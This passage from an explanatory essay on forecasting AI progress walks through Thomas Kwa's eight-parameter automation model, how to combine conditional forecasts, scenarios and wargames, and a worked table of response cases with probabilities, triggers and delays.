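METR's Thomas Kwa tried to answer the objection with a simpler model than the AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters. One of those parameters, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its main variable is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their effective labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). It doubles at 50 percent automation and rises a hundredfold at 99 percent.

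Research output rises by less than effective labour because researchers also need compute. In the model, output is proportional to effective labour raised to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, multiplied by a similar term for compute. With a power of 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only about threefold if compute stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues' main model corresponds to a power of zero.

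Kwa assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that AI would approach full automation without ever reaching it. The median date for 99 percent automation was in 2032. The forecast depended most on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much additional effective compute AI needs to automate the next share of tasks. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

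Kwa's model shows that a forecast of major automation within a decade doesn't require 33 parameters. It is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because Kwa took the parameter values partly from other timeline models and partly from asking people, so the models could agree because they share the same guesses. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

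The simpler model has the advantage of being easier to criticise. Someone who thinks investors will cut back sooner can enter a different compute series and see what changes. But simplicity didn't make it more accurate about 2026. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the model's median is about five years too late, partly because Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions. A forecaster could therefore use a small model to find which responses matter most, and add detail only where there is some evidence of their size.

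### Conditional forecasts, scenarios and exercises

No equation yet predicts whether developers will agree to a slowdown, but forecasters can estimate what would happen with and without one. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions partly because policymakers often ignore ordinary forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell from that whether a particular decision would change the chance.

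To turn conditional forecasts into a single prediction, a forecaster also needs the probability of each condition. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 70 percent without a deliberate slowdown and 30 percent with one. If a slowdown has a 40 percent chance, the overall figure is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30, or 54 percent. Someone who quotes 70 percent as the overall chance is assuming that a slowdown is impossible.

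Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about what a policy does. In another invented example, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. A government imposes a limit in 80 percent of the fast cases, because it is alarmed, and in 20 percent of the slow ones. The limit lowers the chance of a superhuman researcher by 2028 from 90 to 70 percent if progress is fast, and from 30 to 10 percent if it is slow. Because most limits occur in fast cases, the chance is 58 percent if there is a limit and 42 percent if there isn't. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a reader who compares them would conclude that the limit speeds up AI.

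A forecaster can avoid this error by holding the evidence fixed. They could assume that capability scores are at a stated level on the day of the decision, then ask what would happen with and without a limit. They could also imagine that the government decided by tossing a coin.

A branching scenario describes the conditions in more detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, one in which developers race and another in which they slow down. It describes how governments and companies might react to one another, which the forecasters' timeline model could not do. But each ending is one of very many possible paths. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance, so a vivid scenario can seem much more likely than it is. The year 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely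 date, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

They also drew on wargames, in which people play companies, governments and other actors. Players can think of responses that a modeller would have missed, and each has to react to what the others do. METR ran a smaller exercise of this kind in March 2026, described in its *Notes*, in which researchers simulated having AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Such an exercise can show where people would still delay the work.

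Forecasters can use exercises to list possible responses and then estimate the chance of each one separately, because exercises don't provide good probabilities. If eight out of ten games end in a race, the chance of a real race isn't necessarily 80 percent, since the players may share the same assumptions and don't risk their own companies or careers.

### A baseline beside response cases

An AI forecaster can do what the budget agencies do and show responses separately, as a few cases alongside a baseline projection. Each case needs a probability, a delay and a trigger, which is an observable event that would make the case much more likely.

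In this invented example, the best models can complete 40-hour tasks in late 2026, and a forecaster wants to know their time horizon in late 2029. In the baseline, research compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months. The cases with slower compute growth use Whitfill and colleagues' rule that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. A working year is 2,000 hours.

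| Case | Probability | Trigger | Delay | Horizon in late 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no new response | 40% | None | None | 10 years |
| Investors cut growth in research compute to 2.5-fold | 25% | Two large cloud companies reduce their spending plans | 12 months | 2.5 years |
| Governments stop growth in research compute | 10% | A serious incident leads to a new law | 24 months | 15 months |
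| Developers cut growth in research compute to twofold | 10% | The leading companies sign a limit that outsiders can check | 6 months | 9 months |
| AI research shortens the doubling time to 3 months | 15% | Outside evaluators find a further speed-up at two companies | 6 months | 58 years |

The delays matter as much as the size of each response. In this example, governments stop the growth of compute while developers only slow it, but the developers' limit has more effect by late 2029 because it starts 18 months earlier.

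A single number would be a poor summary of the table. The median horizon is 10 years, the same as the baseline, so a reader who saw only the median might think that responses made no difference. The average is almost 14 years because one very fast case outweighs three slow ones. Yet the horizon has a 45 percent chance of being a quarter of the baseline or less.

Responses can happen together. An incident might lead to a new law and also frighten investors, and evidence that AI was speeding up research might make developers more willing to agree on a limit. If two cases are likely to coincide, the forecaster should add a case that combines them instead of treating them as alternatives. A pacing case may also need a second stage for the overhang, since developers could apply unused methods when the limit ends.

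Triggers work best if people agree on them in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering longer timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The best models' 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is approaching the first trigger, though those tasks have clear instructions, which makes them easier than real projects. The second depends on figures that developers would have to publish, so a forecaster should also choose triggers that outsiders can observe directly.

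When a trigger occurs, the forecaster can change the probabilities before the effect appears in the trend. If two cloud companies cut their spending plans in early 2027, the forecaster might raise the investor case from 25 to 60 percent, even though compute in use would keep growing as before for another year. Later, the forecaster can check separately whether the trigger occurred, whether the response followed, how long it took and how large it was. If a single forecast of 10 years missed, the forecaster would know that something was wrong but not which assumption to change.
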